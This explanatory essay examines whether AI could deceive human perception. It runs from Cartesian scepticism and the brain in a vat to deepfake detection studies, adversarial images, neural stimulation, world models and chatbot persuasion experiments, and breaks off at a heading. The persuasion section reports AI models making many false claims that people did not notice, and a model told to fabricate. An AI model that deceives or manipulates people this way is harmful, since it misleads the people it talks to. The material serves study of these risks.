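# Could Advanced AI Change How People Perceive Reality, and Could They Still Trust Their Senses?

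## What does it mean to trust perception, and how could that trust fail?

Trusting perception means treating the way things look, sound and feel as enough reason to believe they are that way. Someone who sees rain on the window believes it is raining and usually does not check. People trust memory and other people's word in much the same way. Philosophers have long asked what justifies this trust, often by imagining a deceiver powerful enough to defeat it. René Descartes imagined a demon in 1641, and twentieth-century philosophers imagined a scientist who keeps a brain in a vat. In the 1999 film *The Matrix*, intelligent machines take the scientist's place.

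Artificial intelligence has brought this old thought experiment closer to something that could be built. Software already produces photographs, voices and video of events that never happened. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds humans in almost every intellectual ability, might also control what reaches a person's eyes, what reaches their brain, or what they remember afterwards, though nobody has shown that one exists now. To see how any of that could work, it helps to start with how perception works without interference.

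### Seeing as inference

The eye registers light, and the same light can come from very different scenes. How much light a surface sends to the eye (its luminance) depends both on the share of light that the surface reflects and on how much light falls on it. Roughly:

luminance = reflectance × illumination

The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the product of how much light falls on the surface and what fraction it reflects. Suppose a pale tile in shadow receives 50 units of light and reflects 60% of it, while a dark tile in full light receives 100 units and reflects 30%. Both send back 30 units, so the light from the tiles isn't enough to tell them apart. In *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*, the computational psychologist Elan Barenholtz gives the everyday example of coal in daylight, which sends more light to the eye than a white page indoors, though people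 still see the coal as black and the page as white.

The vision scientist Edward Adelson illustrated this in 1995 with a famous picture of a checkerboard on which a green cylinder casts a shadow across some of the checks. Tile A, outside the shadow, and tile B, inside it, are the same shade of grey, but A looks much darker. Readers can confirm the match on the Illusions Index page *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion*.

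Adelson's group, the MIT Perceptual Science Group, explains the effect by the cues that vision uses to separate paint from shadow. One is local contrast, which makes tile B look light among darker neighbours and A look dark among lighter ones. Another is edge sharpness. Shadows often have softer edges than paint, so vision tends to discount gradual changes in brightness. The corners where four checks meet also suggest that the edges belong to the surface and not to the lighting. The group considers this a success of the visual system, which is poor at measuring light but good at judging objects. That seems right, because B would be the lighter tile on a real board. The judgement is wrong here only because Adelson drew a shadow on a flat image where no real shadow falls.

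Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, usually gets the credit for the idea that seeing involves "unconscious inference", although Ibn al-Haytham, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, preceded him by more than 800 years. The psychologist Richard Gregory, in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, went a step further and called perceptions hypotheses. They run ahead of what the eye signals: a stone looks hard and heavy, although the eye can signal neither hardness nor weight. Later theorists put the idea into the form of Bayes' theorem:

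P(scene | signal) ∝ P(signal | scene) × P(scene)

The probability of a scene given a signal is proportional to how likely that scene is to produce the signal, multiplied by how probable the scene was beforehand.

Researchers dispute whether brains really compute anything like this. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) warns that a theory this flexible can end up explaining everything. Barenholtz doubts that the brain keeps an inner model of the world, because its job is to produce useful behaviour, which it might do without one. But he too uses Adelson's picture to show that what people see is not what the eye measures, and that is enough for a discussion of deception. *Predictions not commands* quotes Helmholtz's rule that people think they see whatever objects would have to be there to cause the image on the retina. Anyone who can cause that image without the objects can therefore make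 people see objects that aren't there.

### Where a deceiver could intervene

The most familiar way to deceive perception is to interfere outside the body, with the signals that reach the senses. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the example of someone who believes she is looking at a zebra when she is looking at a mule with painted stripes. Her eyes work normally. Other examples are synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI generates or alters, and the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives among actors and props. This kind of deception has to withstand every way the victim might check it, since she can walk round the animal, or touch it and find paint on her fingers.

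Someone who stimulates the nerves directly doesn't have this problem. They don't need a mule, and walking around it doesn't help the victim, because the experiences of walking and of seeing the stripes come from the same source. The victim can still use her memory and reasoning to look for inconsistencies. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, recalls a film in which a computer simulates only California. A character who tries to drive to Nevada finds the road closed, with faint green electronic mountains in the distance.

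A deceiver could also influence what a person concludes and remembers without changing anything they currently see or hear. For example, the person might remember a visit to the zoo that never happened. Such influence ranges from ordinary persuasion to an extreme case that Chalmers describes, in which somebody created a person only recently, with a lifetime of memories already in place. Tampering that extreme is especially hard for victims to detect, because it damages the faculties they would use to detect it.

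Deceptions also differ in how much they cover. A partial deception, such as the painted mule, falsifies some beliefs and leaves the rest intact, so the victim has something to check against. The Prindle Institute's *No Ghosts in the Machine* describes a larger partial deception, an internet full of bots that pass for people, and calls it "a Cartesian nightmare". It does not question whether people met face to face are real. In a total deception, which philosophers call a sceptical scenario, everything would seem to a person as it does now, but most of their beliefs about their surroundings would be false. A few beliefs would still be true, such as the belief that one exists.

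How long the deception has lasted also matters. Chalmers calls someone "envatted" if their mind receives its inputs from a computer simulation and sends its outputs back to it. Suppose that yesterday somebody connected him to a simulation of a trip to Las Vegas. He now believes he is in a Las Vegas casino, and he is wrong, because he still uses "Las Vegas" to mean the city in the world where he grew up. His belief that he was born in Sydney remains true, so this recent envatment deceives him only partially, however vivid the casino is. If someone has been envatted for their whole life, it is much less obvious what they are wrong about. Chalmers thinks they are wrong about very little, a claim that is part of the dispute over whether an AI-made world would be an illusion.

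The distinction between recent and lifelong envatment matters for AI because a superintelligence built in the future could subject people now alive only to recent envatment. If they have been envatted all their lives, the machine responsible already exists, and the worry is about the present world rather than a future technology.

### Descartes's dream and demon

In the first part of his *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes sets out to find something certain. He resolves to withhold belief from anything open to any doubt, just as he would from anything plainly false. He attacks what his beliefs rest on instead of examining them one by one. Most rest on the senses, which have sometimes misled him. But those errors were about things that are tiny or far away, so they give him no reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter dressing gown, holding a piece of paper.

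Dreams do give Descartes a reason for doubt. He has often dreamt that he was dressed and sitting by the fire when he was lying undressed in bed. He objects that he is now moving his hand on purpose and that nothing in sleep is so distinct, but then remembers that similar illusions have deceived him in sleep. He concludes that there are "no certain marks" that distinguish waking from sleep. If so, no present experience, however clear, can guarantee that its objects are there.

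Descartes recognises a limit to the dream argument. Painters who invent a siren still build her from parts of real animals, or at least from real colours, and dreams too must draw on simple ingredients such as shape, number and extension in space. The argument therefore casts doubt on physics, astronomy and medicine but not on arithmetic and geometry, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep.

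To doubt arithmetic, Descartes needs a stronger argument than dreaming. An all-powerful God could make him perceive an earth and sky that don't exist, and could make him go wrong every time he adds two and three. Descartes considers the objection that a good God would not allow this. He answers that a good God should then not allow occasional mistakes either, yet people make them. Denying that God exists doesn't remove the doubt. If chance or fate produced him, he argues, then the less powerful his cause was, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he is always wrong.

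Descartes introduces the demon only after this, and partly for a psychological reason. His old opinions keep creeping back, and he admits that they are "still highly probable". To counter them, he decides to suppose that a malignant demon of great power and cunning has set out to deceive him, that sky, earth, colours and sounds are all illusions, and that he has no hands, eyes or flesh. The demon passage lists only external things; the doubt about sums comes from the deceiving God argument. Later writers usually merge the two, as in the Rebus Community's *Skepticism*, where the evil demon deceives its victim in every belief. The merged demon can both feed a person false experience and corrupt their reasoning. Descartes did not propose to live by the supposition. He remarks that he can allow himself so much distrust because he is seeking knowledge, not deciding how to act.

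### The brain in a vat

In the modern version, a computer replaces the demon. A brain floats in a vat of nutrients, and the computer sends its nerve endings electrical impulses like those a body would send. The Rebus Community credits the scenario to the philosopher Gilbert Harman in 1973 and its popularity to Hilary Putnam, who discussed it in 1981. In Chalmers's more detailed description, the computer simulates a world that includes a body. What that body would see or touch determines the brain's inputs. When the brain issues a command to move, the simulated body moves and the brain's inputs change to match. A recording could not do this, because it would not respond when the victim tried to turn her head.

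To the brain in the vat, everything seems as it does to someone walking in the sun. Unlike the demon, the vat has a mechanism, so one can ask how much computing it would take and whether anyone could connect all the nerves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* notes that in *The Matrix* the operator is a malignant artificial intelligence that humans built.

The argument that philosophers draw from the vat is short. Roush (2010), in *Closure on Skepticism*, states it in terms of hands, and in numbered steps it runs:

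1. If I know that I have hands, then I know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
2. I do not know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about the premises. If having the first thing would mean having the second, and the second is missing, then the first must be missing too.

Step 2 depends on the evidence being the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* presents a version in which a person would have exactly the same experiences as a normal human and as a brain in a vat. By Bayes' theorem, evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Looking at one's hands doesn't help, because the computer would produce the same visual experience.

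Step 1 rests on closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing and competently deduces another from it knows the second thing too. People rely on it constantly. Someone who knows that a meeting is on Tuesday, and deduces that it is not on Wednesday, knows that too. Likewise, if someone knows they have hands and deduces that they are not a handless brain in a vat, closure implies that they know they are not one. So if they make that deduction but still can't rule out being a brain in a vat, they don't know they have hands. Without closure, they could know they have hands even if they couldn't rule out the vat. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick reject the principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* records.

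Descartes asked for certainty, and a reader could settle for less. The closure argument, however, does not depend on certainty, and its conclusion is that people lack ordinary knowledge.

How many beliefs the conclusion covers depends on the details of the vat. The argument works directly only for beliefs that conflict with the scenario. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of believing that snow is white, but a brain in a laboratory could be right about that if there is white snow outside. Putnam avoided the problem by imagining a universe that has only ever contained brains, vats and computers. The argument covers far fewer beliefs if the brain was put in the vat recently. If somebody removed my brain last night, I have no hands this morning, but I may still have been born where I think I was.

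### Two questions about AI

Whether an AI could put people in such a situation and whether the mere possibility already deprives them of knowledge are separate questions that require quite different evidence. The first depends on neuroscience, computing power and how hard it is to keep a deception consistent. Its answer can also be a matter of degree, since a machine might be able to fake a video but not a whole afternoon of someone's experience.

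The closure argument requires only a scenario that nobody can rule out, and Descartes described one in 1641 that involved no machine, a demon that deceives him about the world. Even if engineers proved that no computer could convincingly simulate the world for a brain in a vat, the demon scenario would remain, and a sceptic would add that the engineers had relied on their senses to learn of the proof. Nor is the difficulty philosophers have had in refuting the demon scenario evidence that an AI could deceive people in the same way.

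The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) makes a similar distinction about simulations. He says some scenarios deserve attention because we know from our own science that they are technologically possible, and we have some idea of what intelligent agents would want to do. He distinguishes these from the idea that something weird might be going on for all anyone knows.

The engineering question matters even to someone who isn't worried by the sceptical argument. A zoo visitor can ignore the mere possibility that the zebra she sees is a painted mule, but she has a reason to look more closely once she learns that zoos have started painting mules.

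## How far can existing AI change what people see and hear?

An AI system can change what people see by making something fake for them to look at. Psychologists measure how well this works by presenting people with a mix of real and AI-generated faces, voices or videos and asking which are real. When half the items are real, someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average.

### Faces and voices

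People do slightly better than guessing at telling still pictures of real faces from deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered pictures or recordings, usually of a person. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, including tests of video, audio and text, and found an average of 55.54%. They concluded that people were not reliably better than chance, because the margin of error ran from 48.87% to 62.10%. Stockner and colleagues also found that results varied widely between studies, so an average is a poor guide to how a person would do on any particular fake.

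Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested how well 172 people aged 18 to 30 could tell real faces and voices from synthetic ones. Each person saw 40 faces for 2.75 seconds each and heard 40 short recordings once. Half of each set was synthetic. Participants correctly judged 65.5% of the faces but only 54.0% of the voices, and those who did well on one did not do noticeably better on the other.

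People's confidence was somewhat useful for telling whether they were right about faces, and almost useless for voices. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer was the more confident one about 59% of the time for faces and about 48% for voices, where chance is 50%. People tended to call a voice real because of its inflection, which didn't make them more accurate. Those who paid attention to breathing did a little better.

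Voices are a particular worry because people recognise each other by them. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested AI copies of real people's voices in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. According to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), listeners took the clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time and identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested listeners on 16 excerpts from scam calls, and their average accuracy was below chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech software can now imitate.

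Results depend heavily on which fakes the researchers choose. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, picked difficult pictures, and his 165 users averaged 54%. The faces that Ivory and colleagues used came from Adobe Firefly and had not been picked to be hard. A fake that fools people also may not fool a machine. In *Is this real?*, about 2,200 people rated 200 faces and did no better than chance, while one of the two algorithms was right about 97% of the time, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*. As the headline indicates, people did better than the algorithms on video. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, also found that people outperformed the detectors, especially on poorer footage, and that people and machines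 made different mistakes.

### Video

In the largest recent experiment on everyday scenes, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026, *Sure Enough to Share?*) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, people correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 62.5% of the time, though individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%. Before starting, they predicted an average score of 62%, which was almost exactly right, but they ranked themselves nearly 13 percentile points too high relative to others. People who were overconfident in their judgements of individual clips also tended to be more willing to share them.

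Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) report an apparently worse result in *DF26: We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*. Volunteers watched five-second silent clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. In 232 sessions, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly from technical universities, correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the generated ones. Shykula and colleagues describe the second figure as barely above chance.

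The right baseline here is 24%, not 50%, because the volunteers called 24% of the real clips fake. If they had seen no difference between real and generated clips, they would have called about 24% of the generated ones fake too. They called more than twice that share fake, so they must often have noticed a difference. Averaging their success rates on real and generated clips gives about 64%, close to what Xue and colleagues found.

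Shykula and colleagues use this better comparison when they look at individual generators, and those results do support their subtitle. When LTX 2.3, which Lightricks released in March 2026, started from the first frame of a real video, people called only 25.2% of its clips fake, practically the same as for real footage. The figure comes from only 107 answers, and people caught 76.5% of the clips from another generator, Grok Imagine 1.0. Still, one publicly available model already makes short, silent clips of a speaking person that viewers can't tell from real ones. Several automatic detectors did much better than people on the LTX clips, so the clips do contain traces that people can't see.

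The type of AI video that is hardest to detect may have changed quickly. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people watched 36 clips. They caught clips made by animating a still image most often, 79% of the time, and clips that Veo 3 made from text alone least often, 43% of the time. In *DF26*, animated stills were the hardest to catch. The two experiments used different scenes, so better software might not explain all of the difference. Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* also misjudged real footage of natural scenery about half the time.

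Participants in all these experiments know that some of the items are fake, which probably makes people look better at spotting fakes than they are. Ivory and colleagues point out that people outside a laboratory usually have no such warning and tend to assume that what they see is real. Other features of the experiments have the opposite effect. The clips are short and silent, and participants can't look up who posted them or ask someone who was there.

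### The expert who fails his own tests

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has spent more than twenty years working out whether images are genuine. A New York Times profile published on 14 June 2026 reported that he had begun to fail the tests he sets for other people. He said, "I feel like I'm going blind," according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), a summary of the profile.

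Huxiu's *"现实感"正成为一种阶层资产* ("A sense of reality is becoming a class asset", 2026) retells one of Farid's cases from the profile, involving a video of a missile hitting an Iranian primary school. Farid watched the video at least a hundred times. The camera shook as it would in an amateur's hand, and the shadows fell correctly. The sound of the explosion was delayed by the right amount for its distance, and the missile measured about 18 feet. Everything suggested that the video was real, and other specialists agreed. After a whole day he still couldn't bring himself to write that it was real, so he wrote that he had found no convincing evidence of forgery. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports that the strike did happen, in February 2026, and killed more than 150 people. Farid had trouble accepting evidence that seemed good, and forgery creates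 this problem for every recording.

Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that some fakes now get past detection tools Farid created. According to Huxiu, he can still solve almost any case if he has time, but he often doesn't. He told his students that an average social media post has a half-life of under 90 seconds, and that within 20 minutes "the whole ballgame's basically over".

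He is about as skilled as a viewer can be, which makes his experience useful, but it is one man's account, and neither retelling includes his scores. He also co-founded GetReal, a company that develops detection techniques, as his paper on voice clones discloses. The controlled experiments are better evidence of what most people can do. His experience suggests that even a skilled eye no longer makes up for a lack of measuring instruments and time.

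### Images computed to shift a judgement

Someone fooled by a forged video sees what is on the screen correctly but is wrong about where it came from. Other researchers have studied whether AI can find small changes to a picture that alter what people take it to show.

The method comes from attacks on image classifiers. A classifier is a neural network that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and gives each category, such as "cat" or "truck", a probability. Because the network is a mathematical function, a computer can work out how the probability of "cat" would change if any given pixel became slightly lighter or darker. It can then adjust all the pixels at once in the helpful direction:

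choose δ to maximise P(cat | x + δ), with no pixel changing by more than ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the set of changes, and ε is the largest change allowed, usually measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A photograph of a vase altered this way, called an adversarial image, can still look like a vase to a person while the network labels it a cat.

Changes to a picture that mislead neural networks can also influence people who see it briefly, though for some years only machines seemed vulnerable. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed changes that misled many networks at once, because they expected these to be the most likely to affect people too, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 levels. People saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second before a meaningless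 pattern replaced it. In one version of the test, they had to choose between two categories when the picture showed neither. They chose the category that the changes favoured more often than chance would predict. The same changes had less effect when turned upside down, even though they spoiled the picture about as much.

The short viewing time left open whether the effect would disappear if people could look for longer. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, such as one of a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. But the preference was slight, and people had to choose even when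 neither picture looked like a cat. The experiment shows that invisible changes can influence a guess, which is a much weaker effect than making someone see a cat.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, got a much larger effect by using networks that had been trained on adversarial images to resist them. Meaningless speckle no longer changes such a network's answer, so the computer has to alter features that matter for recognising the object, and people tend to use those features too. Changes made using ordinary networks barely affected people's answers, but changes made using the resistant networks often led people to name a different animal from the one in the original photograph, frequently the one the experimenters had chosen. Gaziv and colleagues call the disruption massive and say people were nearly as sensitive to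 the changes as the networks were.

The changes were small compared with the difference between two unrelated photographs, but they were sometimes visible. If a computer adds enough of a bird's texture and outline to a picture of a dog, the picture does look somewhat like a bird, and someone who says so is not mistaken. This is more like drawing a bird with a few strokes than like hypnosis. The new development is that a computer could find which few changes were enough.

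Later work has targeted individual people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, generated ambiguous handwritten digits that different people read differently. They then adjusted their models to individual participants and used the adjusted models to make digits that would push a particular person towards a particular reading. Ambiguous digits are about the easiest target possible, but the same method could in principle predict what a particular viewer, rather than the average viewer, will see.

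### Driving chosen neurons

An experimenter can choose some neurons and use AI to search for the picture that excites them most. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) did this with macaques in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. They recorded from V4, an area midway through the brain's processing of shape, while the monkeys looked at ordinary images, and fitted a neural network to predict the recordings. They then used the network to generate images intended to excite a chosen recording site as strongly as possible. These images looked like abstract textures, and they raised firing roughly 40% above the highest level the ordinary images had produced. The team also tried to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, with partial success.

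The nearest equivalent in humans uses language. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people as they read 1,000 sentences. They used the internal states of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to each sentence. Then they searched a very large collection of text for sentences predicted to produce very strong or very weak responses, and showed those to new people. The sentences chosen to increase activity in the language areas raised it by about 86% over ordinary sentences, and those chosen to suppress it lowered it by more than 90%.

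The sentences that increased activity in the language areas were odd and hard to parse, while those that suppressed it were plain remarks, such as ones about sitting on a couch. A strange sentence makes these areas work harder whether an AI or a friend wrote it. Nobody in the experiment saw or heard anything that wasn't there, and the monkeys could not say what they saw. *BrainACTIV* (García Cerdas et al., 2025) has since used an image generator to edit photographs so that a model predicts a stronger or weaker response from a chosen region of human visual cortex. These studies show growing control over how active parts of the brain are. To control what someone experiences, an engineer would also have to know which pattern of activity goes with which experience.

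### Worlds that respond to the viewer

Interactive world models are a step towards the responsive simulation that a brain in a vat would need. These networks generate each frame of a video from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, such as pressing a key to turn left. One example is Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025. It turns a written description into a scene that the user can move through, generated at 24 frames per second. According to the company, a scene stayed consistent for a few minutes, the model retained for about one minute what had gone out of view, and the user could take only a limited range of actions.

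OpenAI describes video models as a path to "general purpose simulators of the physical world", and Google promises that users can explore "any world imaginable". *World Simulator* (Cole and Grierson, 2026) quotes both claims and objects that every such model has gaps. Cole and Grierson made an art installation to illustrate one gap, the absence of sex. They passed scenes from a gay erotic film through an open video model, Wan 2.1 VACE, which turned the bodies into kitchen appliances and strange buildings.

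Cole and Grierson's joke works better than their argument. They acknowledge that Wan is not technically a world simulator, and they stopped generation after at most five steps and selected the most effective results from dozens. If a model can't depict sex because its developers filtered the training videos, other developers could choose differently. But Cole and Grierson are right that the marketing shifts between two meanings of "simulation". Researchers often use the word for a limited virtual environment with coherent physics where they can train software agents, which is far from a copy of the world.

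A more damaging criticism is that these models may imitate the look of physical events but get the events wrong. OpenAI conceded in a 2024 report that its model Sora did not show glass shattering correctly and that food did not always change when somebody ate it. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) compared generated continuations of filmed experiments with what really happened, and found that the models' physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the scores are out of date, but the result still explains why we can infer little from a low detection rate for five-second clips about whether people would be fooled for an hour inside a generated world.

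To deceive someone, a world model would only need to get right whatever the person happened to look at or try. Memory is therefore a more serious obstacle than incompleteness. In the film Chalmers recalls, a driver discovers that his world is fake when he reaches the edge of California. Someone in a Genie 3 scene could discover it by walking away from a house, returning a few minutes later and finding it changed.

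World models also need a display to show people what they generate. A virtual reality headset puts a separate image in front of each eye and redraws both as the head moves. This is enough to make people step back from a virtual cliff even though they know they are standing on a carpet. The psychologist Mel Slater calls the feeling of being in the virtual location "place illusion", and stresses that people can have it without believing they are there.

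Headsets are approaching the image quality of ordinary sight one feature at a time. A person with good eyesight can make out detail of about 60 pixels per degree and sees roughly 200 degrees from side to side. In 2025, Meta showed two research prototypes. Tiramisu displayed 90 pixels per degree but covered only 33 degrees, while Boba 3 covered 180 degrees much less sharply. Most headsets also keep the screen at one fixed focal distance, so the eyes turn inwards for a near object without refocusing as they normally would. Wearers still feel the headset's weight and their real surroundings, and their sense of balance registers their actual movements.

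### Stimulating the retina and the brain

Direct stimulation could avoid some of these problems, because it replaces the signal after the lens of the eye or after the eye itself. The most precise demonstration so far is in people with normal sight. Fong and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, mapped the light-sensitive cells in a small patch of each person's retina, then tracked the eye's movements and aimed tiny doses of laser light at one type of colour receptor, the medium-wavelength cones. Ordinary light can't excite these cones alone, because other types of cone respond to the same wavelengths. The five participants saw a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before, which the researchers named "olo". No screen could have produced this colour, but it was a single patch, and people had to keep their gaze steady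 in front of laboratory equipment to see it.

The PRIMA implant is designed to restore some sight to people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Surgeons place a chip 2 millimetres across under the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses sends it an image in infrared light, and the chip's pixels turn the light into electrical pulses. Holz and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025 that 26 of the 32 people they could assess after a year had a meaningful improvement in reading an eye chart. This is a real achievement for people who could not read before, but the vision is black and white, covers a small area and takes months of training to use. The chip has only 378 pixels, while a healthy optic nerve has about a million fibres.

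Stimulating the visual cortex doesn't require a working eye, but it is cruder still. A pulse from one electrode usually makes a person see a phosphene, a spot of light at a particular place. When several electrodes fire together, the spots tend to merge into a blob instead of forming a recognisable shape. In *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision in sighted and blind humans*, Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) stimulated the electrodes in sequence, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm, and people could then recognise the letter. Fernández and colleagues reported in 2021 that a woman who had been blind for 16 years could identify some letters through 96 electrodes over six months. Better software may help choose which electrodes to fire, but it can't make up for the small number of electrodes or remove the need for surgery.

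### Effects that last

Nearly all the methods above change the signal, whether on a screen, at the retina or in the cortex, but not how the person interprets signals. Adversarial images are a partial exception only because a computer has fitted the signal so closely to the way people interpret it. The experience ends when the picture disappears or the current stops, though a belief it caused may remain.

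An intervention changes perception itself only if the person afterwards sees or hears the same thing differently. Ordinary exposure to fakes can have a mild effect of this kind. Ivory and colleagues describe an experiment by Lavan and others in which listeners judged real voices less real when they heard them alongside good clones. They also mention training programmes that made people more suspicious of faces without making them more accurate. Other training does help. Stockner and colleagues found an average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection.

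AI can speed up this sort of learning by altering the pictures that people learn from. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025), in *L-WISE*, used the same kind of resistant network as Gaziv and colleagues, but to make images easier to recognise. They taught beginners to classify unfamiliar things such as moths and skin lesions, showing them easier examples first and exaggerating the features that mattered. In a later test on new, unaltered images, the beginners' accuracy was 33–72% higher, in relative terms, than that of people who had trained in the usual way. They had learned to see differences that they would otherwise have missed, and the ability lasted at least until that test.

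The most literal change to perception comes from an older experiment that used only simple machine learning. In *Learning to associate orientation with color in early visual areas by associative decoded fMRI neurofeedback*, Amano, Shibata and colleagues (2016) showed people vertical black-and-white stripes in a brain scanner. A program estimated how closely activity in their early visual cortex resembled the pattern for red, and rewarded them when the resemblance increased. They didn't know what the reward was for. After three days, they were more likely to see a tinge of red in colourless vertical stripes, and the effect was still there three to five months later.

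That effect lasted longer than any other described here, but it was also one of the smallest. It was a faint tint on one kind of pattern, and producing it required a willing participant to spend days in a scanner. The strongest effects come from tools such as cheap video generators, which can give thousands of strangers a false view of an event without their cooperation. These tools work only through a screen and don't change people's eyesight.

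## How far can existing AI change what people believe and remember?

A deceiver who can't control what someone sees may still influence what they conclude from it or how they remember it later. Chatbots can already do some of this using only text. Psychologists usually measure the effect by asking people how strongly they believe something, letting them chat with an AI, and asking again. A control group either doesn't chat or chats about something unrelated, so researchers can account for changes that would have happened anyway.

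### Arguing people round

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, which involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked about politics with 19 language models. The models were told to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people moved 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 41% further than reading a 200-word argument by the same model.

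AI models told to pack the conversation with facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models information about each person added less than half a point, although many people fear that an AI will persuade them by tailoring its arguments to their personality.

Many of those facts were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the errors is that a model that makes a great many claims will make more false ones too.

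*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people, which the experiments above did not do. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the top performers in a persuasion tournament with more than a thousand entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A separate experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

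| Persuader | Change in attitude compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved only slightly, by an amount small enough to be due to chance. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human persuader.

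The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and machine, those who made more claims persuaded more.

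People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). This is the most worrying result for anyone who wonders whether they could tell that an AI was misleading them. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Someone reading a stream of new facts has no time to check them, and the false ones look the same as the true ones.

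The AI also changed how much money people gave, at least when the sums were small. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off over time. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. These were single conversations, and nobody yet knows whether talking to the same chatbot every day would sustain or increase the effect.

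The participants were also paid, which guaranteed the AI a quarter of an hour of their attention. A campaigner would have to get that attention some other way. Even then, shifting someone's opinion of a government policy by 13 points is a much smaller change than making them believe in a world that doesn't exist.

### Conspiracy theories, in both directions

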